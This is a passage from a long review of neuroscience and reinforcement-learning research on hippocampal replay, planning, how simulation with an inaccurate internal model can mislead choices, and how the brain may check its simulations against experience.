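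Perhaps only some replays influence decisions. Gillespie and colleagues discuss an experiment by Shin, Tang and colleagues in which replay in the hippocampus did not predict the rat's next path. However, activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex was more closely coordinated when the replay matched that path. The prefrontal cortex might be selecting the useful replays, or the rat might have already decided, with its prefrontal activity reflecting that decision. Gillespie and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

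### Training values or keeping memories

Van der Meer and Bendor (2025) reviewed the rodent research in *Awake replay* and found only marginal evidence that replay guides immediate decisions. They favour two other roles. Replay may let an animal learn from simulated experience for later use, much as a Dyna agent does, or it may mark certain memories so that sleep strengthens them first.

Mattar and Daw (2026), in *Planning in the Brain: It's Not What You Think It Is*, take a similar view, according to a summary on the website Neurobriefs. They describe planning as a family of processes in which simulation serves learning, for example by training other brain circuits long before a decision. Simulating options and then choosing between them is only one of these processes.

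Gillespie and colleagues favour the view that replay helps store memories, and they doubt that the replays they recorded trained the values behind the rats' choices. When the reward moved, the rats stopped favouring the old arm within a few trials but kept replaying it through at least two more rounds. If these replays had controlled the rats' preferences, replay of the old arm should have declined along with the preference for it. Training on the old arm would also have been of little use, because the reward did not return there until all eight arms had held it, which rarely happened within a session. However, the rats may not have learned this rule.

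The researchers suggest that replay keeps memories accurate, especially those of rewarding places and of places the animal has not visited recently. They allow that replay may also train values that control only part of behaviour. They cite an experiment by Igata and colleagues in which rats replayed an efficient new route several trials before they began to use it reliably. Training by replay would produce this order, but so would another process that improved the replays first and the behaviour later.

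*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (Ormond, Serka and Johansen, 2023) provides more evidence for storage. Four rats learned to avoid the maze arms where they received shocks, and some of their place cells changed where or how strongly they fired. These cells took part in replay more than the stable cells did, although the two groups fired at similar rates while the rats ran. Ormond and colleagues conclude that replay helps store the new map.

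If replay mainly maintains a map, a mistake would be in the map rather than in stored values, so correcting the map once would fix every later decision that depends on it. None of these experiments introduced a known error to test whether replay also spreads mistakes to stored values.

Habits may not depend on hippocampal replay. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) studied mice that had learned a skill. Neurons in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, later replayed activity from the task, and they did not need the hippocampus to do this. The content of the replay predicted how the mice later improved. The brain can therefore rehearse a learned behaviour without the hippocampal map, which might keep some of the map's errors out of habits.

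### Silencing the hippocampus before a choice

Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues tested whether rats need hippocampal activity while they decide where to go (*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, 2026). Each day, one of six sand-filled wells in a square arena contained food the rats could reach. The rats found that well during learning trials and had to return to it about 90 minutes later.

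Rats learned to solve this task in one of two ways. Some started from different sides of the arena, so they had to remember where the well was in relation to the room, which is a map-based (allocentric) strategy. Others started from the same side throughout a day and could repeat the same turn and run, which is a body-centred (egocentric) strategy. When curtains hid the landmarks, the map-based rats searched almost at random, while the body-centred rats did as well as before.

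The researchers then used a light-sensitive protein to silence neurons in CA1, part of the hippocampus, while a rat waited in the start box. The map-based rats chose the correct well less often but still did better than chance. The body-centred rats were unaffected, as were control rats without the protein. Keeping the light on while the rats crossed the arena caused no significant further drop in accuracy, so the period before they set off seems to have mattered most.

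This is better evidence for an immediate role than Jadhav's result, because these rats had mastered the task before the silencing began. It shows that they needed hippocampal activity shortly before a map-based choice, but not what they needed it for. A rat might use this activity to simulate routes or to recall which well had the food, and silencing the hippocampus would interfere with either.

In other rats, the researchers recorded which CA1 cells were active during the ten seconds before the rat left the start box. Cells that represented the well the rat would visit first were active more often than expected by chance, whether or not it was the right well. This was true even before the day's first learning trial, when the rat could not know where the food was. So the activity was related to where the rat was about to go, not just to where it remembered finding food. The activity could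 still have followed from a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

These recordings do not establish that the activity was ripple replay. Gobbo and colleagues used calcium imaging, which detects active cells by a fluorescent signal that changes more slowly than the cells' spikes. Their camera took 20 images a second, so a replay of 100 to 300 milliseconds would span only two to six images, too few to show the order in which the cells fired. The researchers state that their findings cannot be extended to replay or to activity organised by the theta rhythm.

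The published paper is also worded more cautiously than the 2025 preprint, which was titled *Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice* and had an abstract that began with replay. The final title and abstract refer to how the hippocampus represents space. The light reduced ripples in tests on five anaesthetised rats, but it also silenced cells between ripples, so the effect on choice could come from losing either kind of activity.

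### Disrupting ripples and changing what they contain

Suppressing ripples can show that the brain needs something that happens during them, but it affects replays of every path at once, so it does not show that replaying a particular path mattered.

*Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites an experiment in which lengthening ripples improved memory and shortening them impaired it. General disturbance to the brain is less likely to explain an improvement than a deficit. But lengthening a ripple does not show which of the replayed paths was useful.

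A more specific method is to disturb the order of firing while leaving the cells active. Gobbo and colleagues describe experiments that did this on the cheeseboard maze, a board with many wells that may hold food. Removing the order from both replay and theta sweeps made animals worse at a task that required flexible navigation, but not at one that required only a simple association with their surroundings. The order of firing must therefore matter for flexible navigation, but the experiments don't show whether the animals needed it in replay, in theta sweeps or in both.

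To test whether the content of replay matters, researchers have to disrupt some replays and spare others. Gridchyn and colleagues did this in a 2020 sleep experiment. Rats learned where to find food in two environments. While the rats rested afterward, the researchers decoded their hippocampal activity in real time and interrupted it only when it represented one particular environment. The rats later had more trouble remembering the food locations in that environment. This is causal evidence that the content of replay affects later memory, but it does not show whether the rats lost part of the map or the values attached to it.

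Researchers could test planning by using the same method just before a choice. They could interrupt replays of the left arm in some sessions and an equal number of replays of the right arm in others. If the rat uses these replays to decide, the interruptions should affect the next choice. If the replays train stored values, the effect should build up over many trials and continue after the interruptions stop. Researchers would need to measure how long the effect lasts, because an effect on the next choice alone would not rule out training. A changed value can also influence behaviour immediately.

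Replay can also come before a choice that does not depend on it. Gobbo and colleagues point out that hippocampal sequences run towards an important place when rats return home in an open arena, yet inactivating the hippocampus with drugs does not obviously change how the rats return. They may have another way to get home without it. So even a close match between replay and the next route, like the one Pfeiffer and Foster found, is weak evidence that the rat needed the replay.

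### Planning in the prefrontal cortex

Some planning may not need replay or any other step-by-step simulation. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prefrontal cortex can work out a whole route at once. The theory builds on recordings in which different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different future steps at the same time. One group might represent the animal's location after its next move, and another its location after the following move.

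The connections between the groups reflect what is possible in the world. Neurons excite each other if they represent compatible parts of one future and inhibit each other if they represent incompatible futures. When the network receives the animal's current location and its goal, its activity settles into a stable pattern that connects the two. Researchers call this kind of pattern an attractor, and the team calls this network a spacetime attractor. The brain may use a similar process in vision, when it fills in the hidden part of an object from the visible part.

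In the six-square maze, the present location would activate the neurons for "at A now", and the goal would activate those for "at C after four moves". The neurons for "at B after one move" and "at D after one move" would both get support from the present location. Only the D neurons would also get support from the goal, because only D can lead to C in the remaining three moves, through E and F. The D neurons would then suppress the B neurons, because the animal cannot be in both squares at once. The network would settle on the full route without simulating one path after another.

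The team also trained artificial networks on difficult planning tasks without building this solution into them. The networks developed the same kind of activity and connections, so learning can produce such a system, but this does not show that the brain uses one. Jensen says in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) that the team still has to test the theory in a real brain. One test is to check whether prefrontal neurons excite and inhibit each other in the predicted pattern.

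If the theory is right, an animal could plan just before it chooses without using replay, which might explain why so many of the choices in Gillespie's task followed no replay of the chosen arm. The theory would also weaken the link between planning at the moment of choice and quick recovery from errors. The planning agent at the start of this section recovered after one failed push because it could correct a single entry in a table. A spacetime attractor stores its knowledge of what leads to what in the connections between neurons. If those connections allowed a move from B to C, the network could keep choosing the blocked shortcut until the connections changed, even though it made a new plan each time.

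## What happens when replay runs on a wrong model?

Replay from a wrong model can still improve choices if the model is less wrong than the values already stored. If the model is more wrong than those values, replay can make choices worse while appearing to improve them. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on people and a computational model that a team including two of the experimenters later fitted to the experiment's results.

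### Eight images in a hidden layout

In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) gave 40 people a task with eight images, such as a frog, a tomato and a house, arranged in two rows of four. Each image was worth between 0 and 10 points. Participants memorised the points beforehand but never saw the layout. They had to learn it by moving up, down, left or right between images, and moving off one edge led to the opposite edge.

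Participants made one move on some trials and two on others, and earned the points for each image they reached. The best first move usually differed between one-move and two-move trials, because an image worth little could be next to one worth a lot. After two of the five blocks, the researchers changed how many points the images were worth. Before the last block, they told participants that two pairs of images had swapped places. Participants who knew the layout could plan new moves at once, while those who relied on stored values had to relearn by trial and error.

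The researchers measured flexibility by how well people adapted their moves to how many they were allowed. More flexible people also coped better with both changes and later drew more accurate maps of the layout.

The researchers looked for replay with magnetoencephalography and a decoding program, as Liu and colleagues had done in their picture-ordering study. They found that after a person moved from one image to another, signs of the first image appeared, followed about 130 milliseconds later by signs of the second. These sequences appeared mainly in flexible people and after surprising results.

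The 25 people with measurable replay were less likely to choose a move again from the same image the more strongly they replayed it (p = 0.04). These changes in choice raised the share of available points that people collected by 11.1%. People therefore seemed to replay bad choices more, and later avoided them. However, the average correlation was only about 0.04. It could also arise without any effect of replay, because a surprising result might both trigger replay and change the next choice.

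During the two-minute rests between blocks, replay was instead stronger in less flexible people and followed the moves they made most often. In the rest after participants had learned the new points, they also replayed moves that they chose in the next block. They must have used some memory of the layout, because they had not yet tried those moves with the new points. But people with more replay at rest did not earn more overall.

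### Two kinds of forgetting

In *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022) used a simulated agent to show that replaying bad moves can help a forgetful learner. The agent, which resembles Dyna-Q, chooses moves only by their stored values. It also remembers the layout as the probability that each move from each image leads to each other image.

1. **Learn from the move.** The agent shifts the stored value of the move towards the points it received, and raises the remembered probability of the result it saw.
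2. **Consult the layout.** For every image s and move m, it calculates the points the layout predicts, Q̂(s,m) = Σ T(s,m,s′) R(s′). T is the remembered probability of reaching image s′, and R is that image's points.
3. **Estimate the gain.** It works out how replaying each move would change its choices, and how many points that change should be worth.
4. **Replay.** If the largest expected benefit exceeds a threshold, the agent shifts that move's stored value towards Q̂. It then recalculates and repeats until no replay exceeds the threshold.
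5. **Forget.** Stored values drift towards the average reward the agent has received so far. The remembered layout drifts towards treating all seven other images as equally likely results of any move.

The agent treats need as equal for all images, because trials start from many different ones.

Forgetting distorts the values of bad moves more than those of good ones. Suppose one move earns 10 points and another earns 1, as in one of the researchers' simulations. An agent that usually picks the good move might receive 9 points on average. If forgetting shifts both stored values 70% of the way towards 9, the good move falls only from 10 to 9.3, but the bad move rises from 1 to 6.6. The agent also makes the good move more often, so real experience keeps correcting that move's value, while the bad move's value depends more on replay.

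We can calculate which replay the agent would pick if we assume that each replay replaces a move's stored value with the value the agent predicts from its memory of the layout. We also assume that the agent picks the higher-valued move eᵈ times as often as the other, where d is the difference between their stored values. Before any replay, it makes the bad move about 6% of the time. If the agent remembers the layout accurately, it predicts 10 points for the good move and 1 for the bad one. If it has completely forgotten the layout, it treats both results as equally likely after either move, so it predicts 5.5 points for each.

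| Layout | Move replayed | Stored value | Expected gain | Real change in average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Bad | 6.6 → 1 | 0.52 | +0.56 |
| Accurate | Good | 9.3 → 10 | 0.10 | +0.28 |
| Forgotten | Bad | 6.6 → 5.5 | 0.16 | +0.37 |
| Forgotten | Good | 9.3 → 5.5 | 0.76 | −6.19 |

With an accurate layout, the agent replays the bad move first, as people in the experiment seemed to do. Replaying the bad move helps even with the forgotten layout, because it lowers the move's estimated value from 6.6 to 5.5, which is closer to the truth. But replaying the good move with the forgotten layout lowers its estimated value below that of the bad move, so the agent switches to the bad move most of the time. The agent calculates a gain from the switch because its estimate for the bad move is still 6.6.

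The agent does not go on to correct the mistake, because replaying the bad move next would bring both values to 5.5. With the values equal, the agent would expect no gain from changing how often it picks each move.

Antonov and colleagues ran their agent on the eight-image task with many combinations of forgetting rates. When stored values faded quickly, replay clearly improved performance as long as the agent forgot the layout slowly.

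### What the threshold can and cannot stop

The threshold is meant to limit how much a doubtful layout can change the stored values. As replay brings the stored values closer to the layout's predictions, the expected gains shrink, and the agent stops replaying when they fall below the threshold. Without a threshold, it would keep adjusting good values for tiny improvements that might not be real.

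However, the agent calculates expected gain from the same layout, which may be wrong. In the table, a threshold of 0.6 would block the three helpful replays and allow the harmful one. A threshold on expected gain therefore protects the agent from small mistakes but not from an error that produces a large expected gain.

Smaller updates would work better in this example. If each replay moved the stored value only a fifth of the way to the prediction, the good move's value would fall to about 8.5, still well above the bad move's. The agent would expect a loss from the replay and reject it. This protection depends on the gap between the two values, and many small updates could still add up to a large one if the agent had some other reason to make them.

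The threshold is also a model parameter that the researchers fitted to each participant. No one has observed a brain circuit that applies it. Antonov and colleagues acknowledge that their gain calculation is not psychologically realistic, because it uses a policy that would exist only after the replay.

### Fitting the agent to individual people

The researchers adjusted the agent separately for each participant until its earnings in each part of the experiment resembled that person's. For 20 people, the fitted agent replayed more than 0.3 times per trial, which might be often enough to measure. These 20 agents replayed bad moves more often than good ones, and replay raised their chance of choosing the best move by about 5% on average.

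For two of the 20 participants, replay did more harm than good, and the models fitted to both had very high rates of forgetting the layout. In one simulated trial for such a participant, the best move from one image was left, but the stored values and the remembered layout both favoured up and down. Replay lowered the value of moving left further. The agent estimated that its choices from that image had improved by 0.5 points, but they had become 0.03 points worse. Over the whole experiment, replay after a trial made this agent's choices worse by 0.075 points on average.

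A higher threshold did not clearly protect people from this. People with higher fitted thresholds tended to benefit slightly more from replay, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), and with only 20 people, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Antonov and colleagues conclude that replay can be dangerous for people who cannot judge how far to trust their own model.

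These harmful replays come from simulations, not from brain recordings. The agent has 17 kinds of adjustable parameter but was fitted only to each person's earnings in three periods per block, a total of 15 scores. Quite different settings might therefore fit the same person about equally well. The agents also replayed moves from elsewhere in the layout more often than the moves they had just made, a kind of replay that the brain recordings had not shown. The researchers suggest that this replay was hard to detect because people were unsure of those parts of the layout, whereas the decoding program had learned from images they could see clearly.

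### Learning from imagined events

Experiments on deliberate imagination give causal evidence that simulated events can change preferences, because the experimenters decide what people imagine. Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked participants to name places and people they knew and rate how much they liked each. The researchers then paired neutrally rated places with people the participant liked or disliked, and had the participant repeatedly imagine meeting each person at the paired place.

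Participants later liked a place more if they had imagined meeting someone they liked there than if they had imagined meeting someone they disliked. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations in the first study, which had 18 participants, and 0.69 in a preregistered replication with 30. In the first study, however, liking also rose for places paired with disliked people. Repeatedly imagining a place may make it more appealing, whatever people imagine happening there.

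*Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to a task with choices. On each of 96 trials, a participant chose between two acquaintances, read a sentence about the chosen one and imagined the scene for eight seconds. The acquaintance might wish them a happy birthday, for example, or return their bicycle broken. Some acquaintances appeared in pleasant scenes 80% of the time and others 30%.

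The 49 participants learned to choose the acquaintances with more pleasant scenes. This alone is weak evidence of learning from imagination, because they were trying to pick whoever would bring a pleasant scene and could have learned this from the sentences. Their separate ratings of how much they liked each person are more informative. These ratings rose for the acquaintances with mostly pleasant scenes (r = 0.49, where 1 is the largest possible effect) and did not change reliably for the others.

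A simple learning rule fitted the choices better than four alternatives did. After each scene, it updates the value Q of the chosen person by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is 1 if the participant found the imagined scene pleasant and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate. The difference r − Q is a prediction error, although nothing has happened outside the person's head except the appearance of a sentence. Activity in the ventral striatum followed this error from trial to trial. Since every participant both read and imagined the scenes, the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

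Imagining something unpleasant can also produce fear. Mueller, Sperl and Panitz (2019), in *Aversive Imagery Causes De Novo Fear Conditioning*, paired a face with a cue to imagine something aversive. Participants came to rate the face as more threatening and startled more strongly when they saw it, although it had never appeared with anything unpleasant in reality. Panitz and Mueller (2026), in *Imagery-based fear conditioning enhances the late positive potential*, report that this learning also changes an electrical brain response.

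None of these experiments shows that replay causes the learning. A person imagines a scene deliberately for several seconds, whereas replay of a path takes a fraction of a second. The researchers also chose the outcome or emotional tone of the scenes, so the experiments test whether people can learn from a simulated outcome, not whether people's own models predict outcomes correctly.

### Psychosis and schizophrenia

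Some researchers suggest that faulty simulation contributes to psychosis. Nalluru and colleagues propose that disturbances in the hippocampus's generative model could explain both hallucinations, in which people hear or see things that are not there, and delusions, which are false beliefs held with great conviction.

The Helmholtz machine, an artificial network used as an illustration, trains partly on examples it generates from its own model of the world. If the brain trains on examples from a wrong model, it could learn to interpret real sensations in the same wrong way. This is a possible mechanism for psychosis, but it has not been measured as a cause. *The shallow cognitive map hypothesis* proposes a narrower theory, which links disorganised thinking in schizophrenia to disorganised maps in the hippocampus.

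Measurements of replay in schizophrenia suggest a somewhat different problem. In *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia*, Nour, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared 28 patients with 27 people without the disorder. Participants worked out two hidden sequences of four pictures each, in a task like the one Liu and colleagues used. The patients learned the order more slowly, but by the end the two groups knew it about equally well.

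During five minutes of rest after learning, the comparison group replayed the hidden sequences forwards, with 40 to 60 milliseconds between pictures. The patients showed no significant replay. Replay also increased less from before to after learning in patients than in the comparison group, even when the researchers excluded patients taking antipsychotic medication. Yet ripple-frequency brain activity rose more in patients at moments of likely replay.

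Learning made the comparison group's brain responses more alike for pictures in the same position of the two sequences, such as the second picture of each. In patients, responses instead became more alike for pictures in neighbouring positions, which would be expected if their map of the task was less distinct.

These results are correlations, so they do not establish whether weak replay causes a poor map, a poor map causes weak replay, or something else causes both. The amount of replay was not clearly related to the patients' symptoms. Kern and colleagues found that the method may also miss replay that occurs less than about once a second, so patients may replay less often rather than not at all. *Reduced coupling between offline neural replay events and default mode network activation*, a later paper by Nour, Liu and colleagues (2023), reports that replay in schizophrenia is less closely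 tied to activity in a network of brain areas that is active at rest.

The patients' main problem may be too little replay of relationships they have worked out, which is different from too much replay of a false model. Nour and colleagues suggest that paranoia might come from faulty inferences about things a person has not observed, such as other people's intentions, but their experiment did not test this. Hallucinations may also involve a failure of reality monitoring, in which a person mistakes internally generated experience for perception.

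### Worry without feedback

Repeatedly imagining bad outcomes might maintain anxiety through learning similar to that in the acquaintance experiment. Suppose nine out of ten parties are pleasant, but a worried person imagines a bad party nine times out of ten. If each imagined party updates the value of going to a party by the rule above, that value settles around 0.1 instead of 0.9. The person then stays at home and misses the real parties that could correct it.

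Dabas and colleagues suggest that learning from simulation without feedback may help sustain mood and anxiety disorders. They cite evidence that people with more anxiety or depression learn faster from negative outcomes, which would make the problem worse. But they excluded people with a history of psychiatric disorders, and participants' liking did not fall even for acquaintances who appeared in mostly neutral or unpleasant scenes. The fear experiment with faces is better causal evidence that imagination can have a negative effect, though it does not show that such learning produces a lasting disorder.

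### Is any of this model exploitation?

The harmful replay in the table misleads the agent because the agent compares a value it has just replayed with one it has not. A completely forgotten layout predicts 5.5 points for both moves, so the model gives no reason to prefer the bad one. The error is therefore not quite model exploitation, which requires the model to rank a worse policy above a better one.

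A partly forgotten layout can lead an agent to rank moves in the wrong order. Suppose the images are worth 5 points on average. One move leads to an image worth 9, but the agent rarely makes it, so the layout's prediction has faded 70% of the way to the average, to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2 points. A more familiar move leads to an image worth 7, and its prediction has faded only 10% of the way, to 6.8. An agent trained on this layout would prefer the second move, even though it leads to an image worth 2 points less.

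The simulated participant whose layout favoured up and down over left appears to meet the definition of exploitation. Replay made this agent more likely to follow the layout's wrong order, and its real prospects fell while its estimate of them rose. However, the loss in that trial was only 0.03 points, and it was found in a fitted agent rather than in brain recordings.

Forgetting also limits how badly an agent can be misled. Because forgetting pulls predictions towards an average, it cannot make any move look better than reaching the best image. A neural network's predictions about unfamiliar situations have no such built-in limit. For example, the Doom agent's model predicted almost perfect survival for policies that failed in the real game.

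The imagined meetings do not show exploitation either. Participants liked some places and people more without having learned anything new about them, but the researchers had no independent measure of which would be better to visit or meet. The results show that imagined outcomes can change values, which is necessary for exploitation to affect an agent's stored values.

Worry is harder to classify. If people wrongly believe that parties usually go badly, their model ranks staying at home above going out, even though going out would be better. This counts as exploitation under Bhamidipaty and colleagues' definition, which depends only on how the options are ranked. But the model underrates the party and is accurate about the evening at home, so people who stay in are not disappointed and don't discover the error.

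Other people may know that most parties are pleasant and still imagine the bad ones too often. This bias can be harmful, but it isn't model exploitation, because their model is accurate. Prioritized experience replay corrects for a similar bias by making smaller updates for the transitions it samples more often, but none of these experiments tested whether people make a comparable correction.

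## How does the brain check its simulations against reality?

A check on the brain's simulations has to use information from outside the model, because more simulation can't correct the model's errors. Several features of the brain could provide this information or at least limit the damage from those errors. Researchers studied most of these features to explain memory, habits or perception, so it is an inference that they protect against model exploitation.

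### Correction by experience

The simplest way to check a simulation is to act. Dyna alternates real and simulated moves but updates its model only from the real ones. An animal that runs, pauses and runs again could correct its model the same way. Exploitation speeds up the correction of overrated shortcuts, because the agent soon tries them, but it may never try an underrated route.

The harm an error does depends on how fast the model changes. Suppose the model of the six-square maze is missing the wall between B and C, and each failed push lowers the predicted chance of getting through by a fifth. An agent that plans afresh before every move would push nine times before going back to A. If it took the first failure as proof that the way was blocked, it would push only once, but it would also abandon a good route whenever a door stuck.

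According to one long-standing proposal, the brain detects failed predictions in CA1, the region through which most of the hippocampus's output passes. CA1 receives signals about the present surroundings directly from the entorhinal cortex, as well as signals from CA3, a region whose densely connected cells can complete a remembered pattern from a fragment. Nalluru and colleagues suggest that CA1 could compare the two sets of signals and compute a prediction error.

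Some recordings support this. *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* describes an experiment by Fyhn and colleagues in which rats learned to find an escape platform in a ring-shaped water maze. Once the rats knew its position, their CA1 cells were fairly quiet. When the researchers moved the platform, the cells fired more as the rats found it in its new place. The cells did not fire more when the platform moved on every trial, so the increase required both a new position and an expectation that the platform would be somewhere else.

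CA1 cells also respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. According to *Hippocampal Hyperactivity as a Druggable Circuit-Level Origin of Aberrant Salience in Schizophrenia*, cutting the connections from CA3 made responses to familiar stimuli grow instead of shrink. This fits the idea that predictions from CA3 normally cancel the input they match.

*The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* gives a reason to doubt that comparison is CA1's main function. If it were, blocking either of the two inputs being compared should harm memory about as much as removing the whole hippocampus, but experiments that blocked one input found narrower memory problems. Other brain areas may detect the errors first. *Mnemonic prediction errors bias hippocampal states* (2020) cites studies of people and monkeys whose visual cortex responded more strongly to pictures that violated a learned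 expectation, and such signals could then reach the hippocampus.

Wherever the comparison happens, it needs evidence from the world. A rat that replays a path in its sleep gets no sensory information about that path, so CA1 has nothing to compare the replay with. Mismatch detection can therefore check a prediction from replay only after the animal acts on it.

### Maps after a detour

The brain may keep an old model even after detecting an error in it. Nalluru and colleagues discuss rats that learned to fear a sound because a shock followed it. When researchers stopped the shocks abruptly, the fear faded, but it usually came back when the rats returned to the place where they had been shocked. When Gershman and colleagues phased the shocks out gradually, they found that the fear did not come back. One explanation is that small errors adjust an existing model, while a large error makes the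 brain start a new one and keep the old one.

*Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi, 2025) reports something similar in maps of space. Five rats ran for food along a square of four straight tracks. The researchers replaced the middle 50 centimetres of one track with a U-shaped detour three times as long, did the same to a second track in the next session, and then restored the original square. The rats had about two hours to sleep between sessions.

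The map changed quickly when the detour appeared. Place cells fired in a pattern unrelated to the one on the missing section, and theta sweeps along the detour began within the first lap or two. The return to the old map after the track was restored was less complete. In the end sections of the altered tracks, which had never moved, 32% of the cells' firing patterns went back to their original form, but 21% kept the form they had taken during the detour. On tracks without a detour, 14% showed a lasting change of this kind, so much of the 21% might have occurred anyway.

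The rats also replayed a detour while resting after it had closed, and they did so more often than before they had first run it. As they ran along the restored track, the closed detour briefly reappeared in their brain activity. This activity became weaker over successive laps.

Experience therefore added the current route to the rats' map, but replay could still draw on the old one. Keeping both is useful if the detour might return. It could also mislead a rat that trained on the closed path as if it were open, but this experiment couldn't reveal such harm because the rats couldn't choose their route. Where rats did have to find their way around moved barriers, their replays mostly followed the open routes.

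### Reward signals that move earlier

Predictions of reward also change with experience. Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, followed the same hippocampal cells in seven mice for weeks. The mice learned to touch the correct one of two squares on a screen and then ran to the other end of the box for a reward. Of 225 cells that responded to the reward, 47 (21%) gradually began to respond earlier, compared with 5% expected by chance. In 28 of these cells, the response eventually came while the mouse was approaching the reward or touching the screen.

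The researchers reproduced the shift with a temporal-difference model, which learns from the difference between successive predictions, as Dyna does when it updates a value. In *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards* (Petrova, 2026), a PsyPost news article, the study's senior author, Mark Brandon, says the brain's internal model is "updated day by day as the brain learns from prediction errors".

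This is a reasonable interpretation, but the reward port never moved, so the mice had no false belief about its location to correct. The experiment followed a prediction as it developed, and it measured activity during the task, not during replay. A change that takes weeks would also be too slow to stop an animal from exploiting an error the same day.

In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) changed the location of a hidden reward in virtual environments that mice ran through. Some CA1 cells shifted their firing fields to stay at the same position relative to the reward. Part of the map can therefore adjust to a change in the world, though this result also comes from mice performing a task.

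### Control by the less uncertain system

Experience corrects a model only after the animal has made a mistake. An animal could avoid some mistakes by not relying on its model where the model is unreliable. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain does something like this. In their theory, a model-based system centred on the prefrontal cortex competes with a model-free system in the dorsolateral striatum. For each action, the brain uses whichever system's value estimate is less uncertain.

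The theory explains a puzzle about habits. Rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray for a pellet. Researchers make the pellets unappealing, for instance by pairing them with illness, and test the rats without delivering any food. After moderate training, the rats press less, as they would if a model-based system were in control, but after long training they keep pressing. If they have learned two actions for two different foods, however, they still respond less for the unwanted food even after long training.

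Uncertainty here means the variance of an estimate, or how widely the plausible values spread given the data. It differs from risk. A lever that gives a reward exactly half the time is risky, but an animal that knows those odds is not uncertain about the lever's value.

The two systems' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. A model uses data efficiently because one discovery about the food immediately changes the value of every action that leads there, while stored values change only over repeated trips. But searching a model takes effort, so the brain has to approximate, which adds some error at every step. The invented variances below show how the balance can change.

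| Action | Model: lack of data | Model: search error | Model: total | Stored value | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, short training | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.060 | Model |
| Lever, long training | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.012 | Stored value |
| Food tray, long training | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.012 | Model |

The lever is two steps from the food and the tray only one, so search adds less error to the value of entering the tray. This would explain why rats remain sensitive to the food's value at the tray after they have lost that sensitivity at the lever, although Daw and colleagues find the evidence for that difference less persuasive.

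The same rule could limit exploitation. An agent at A whose model is missing the wall predicts that moving right is worth 0.90. Its stored value for moving right, learned from real trips, is 0.59, while moving down is worth 0.73. If the model's estimate for moving right is more uncertain than the stored value, the agent uses 0.59 and correctly goes down. The rule also avoids repeating the selection effect, because it picks the more certain estimate rather than the higher one.

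But this protection depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If the model is wrong about the wall but its estimate has low uncertainty, the agent uses 0.90 and walks into the dead end. The rule also compares the two systems' uncertainties only with each other. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, the model had the lower uncertainty early in training, so it controlled the agent's choices when it had the least data.

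Replay could weaken the protection further. For simplicity, Daw and colleagues treated the two systems as separate, though they expected them to interact. If replay trains stored values, as simulated moves do in Dyna, the missing wall affects both estimates. The stored value might even seem more certain after many simulated trips, although the agent has learned nothing new about the maze.

### Testing arbitration in people

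Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) found evidence that how much people rely on their model-free and model-based systems depends on how reliable each system's predictions are. In their theory, the brain estimates reliability from recent prediction errors, because calculating a full variance for every action would take a lot of effort. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) describes the brain as tracking the size of errors about reward for the model-free system, and errors about which state comes next for the model-based system. If the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the state that followed, the error is 0.1.

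The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the frontal lobe, tracked the reliability of both systems. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) reports activity in an overlapping area when people weighed social information against their own experience, which suggests the region's role is fairly general.

Prediction errors are an imperfect measure of what a model doesn't know. Even a perfect model makes them when outcomes are unpredictable, and they never occur for places the animal doesn't visit, however wrong the model is about those places. Past errors therefore give little warning about the unfamiliar states that a planner often reaches by exploiting flaws in the model.

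In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) tested how the difficulty of planning affects the balance. Twenty-four people made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens whose cash value changed from trial to trial. In some blocks, a choice led to its usual result 90% of the time, and in others only 50%. The second choice offered either two or four options.

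People relied more on model-based control when there were more options, but fell back on stored values when the task was both complex and unpredictable. Falling back probably didn't improve their choices, because in the researchers' simulations a model-based agent chose better than a model-free one in all four conditions. People therefore more likely did it to save effort than to guard against a poor model.

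Other evidence is also hard to interpret as protection against inaccurate predictions. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, made people more model-free by disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. This shows that model-based control depends on that region, but not that the brain assigns control by uncertainty. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed that the field's standard task involves no real trade-off between accuracy and effort, so how people divide control in that task gives little evidence of whether they are avoiding inaccurate predictions.

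The brain may even rely more on its model in unfamiliar states. *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning* (2024) proposes a rule in which each new state increases the weight on model-based control and each familiar one reduces it. If the counts of new and familiar states both start at 1, four new states in a row raise the model-based share from one half to five sixths. Relying on the model makes sense when someone has no stored values to use yet, but a learned model also tends to be least accurate in new states.

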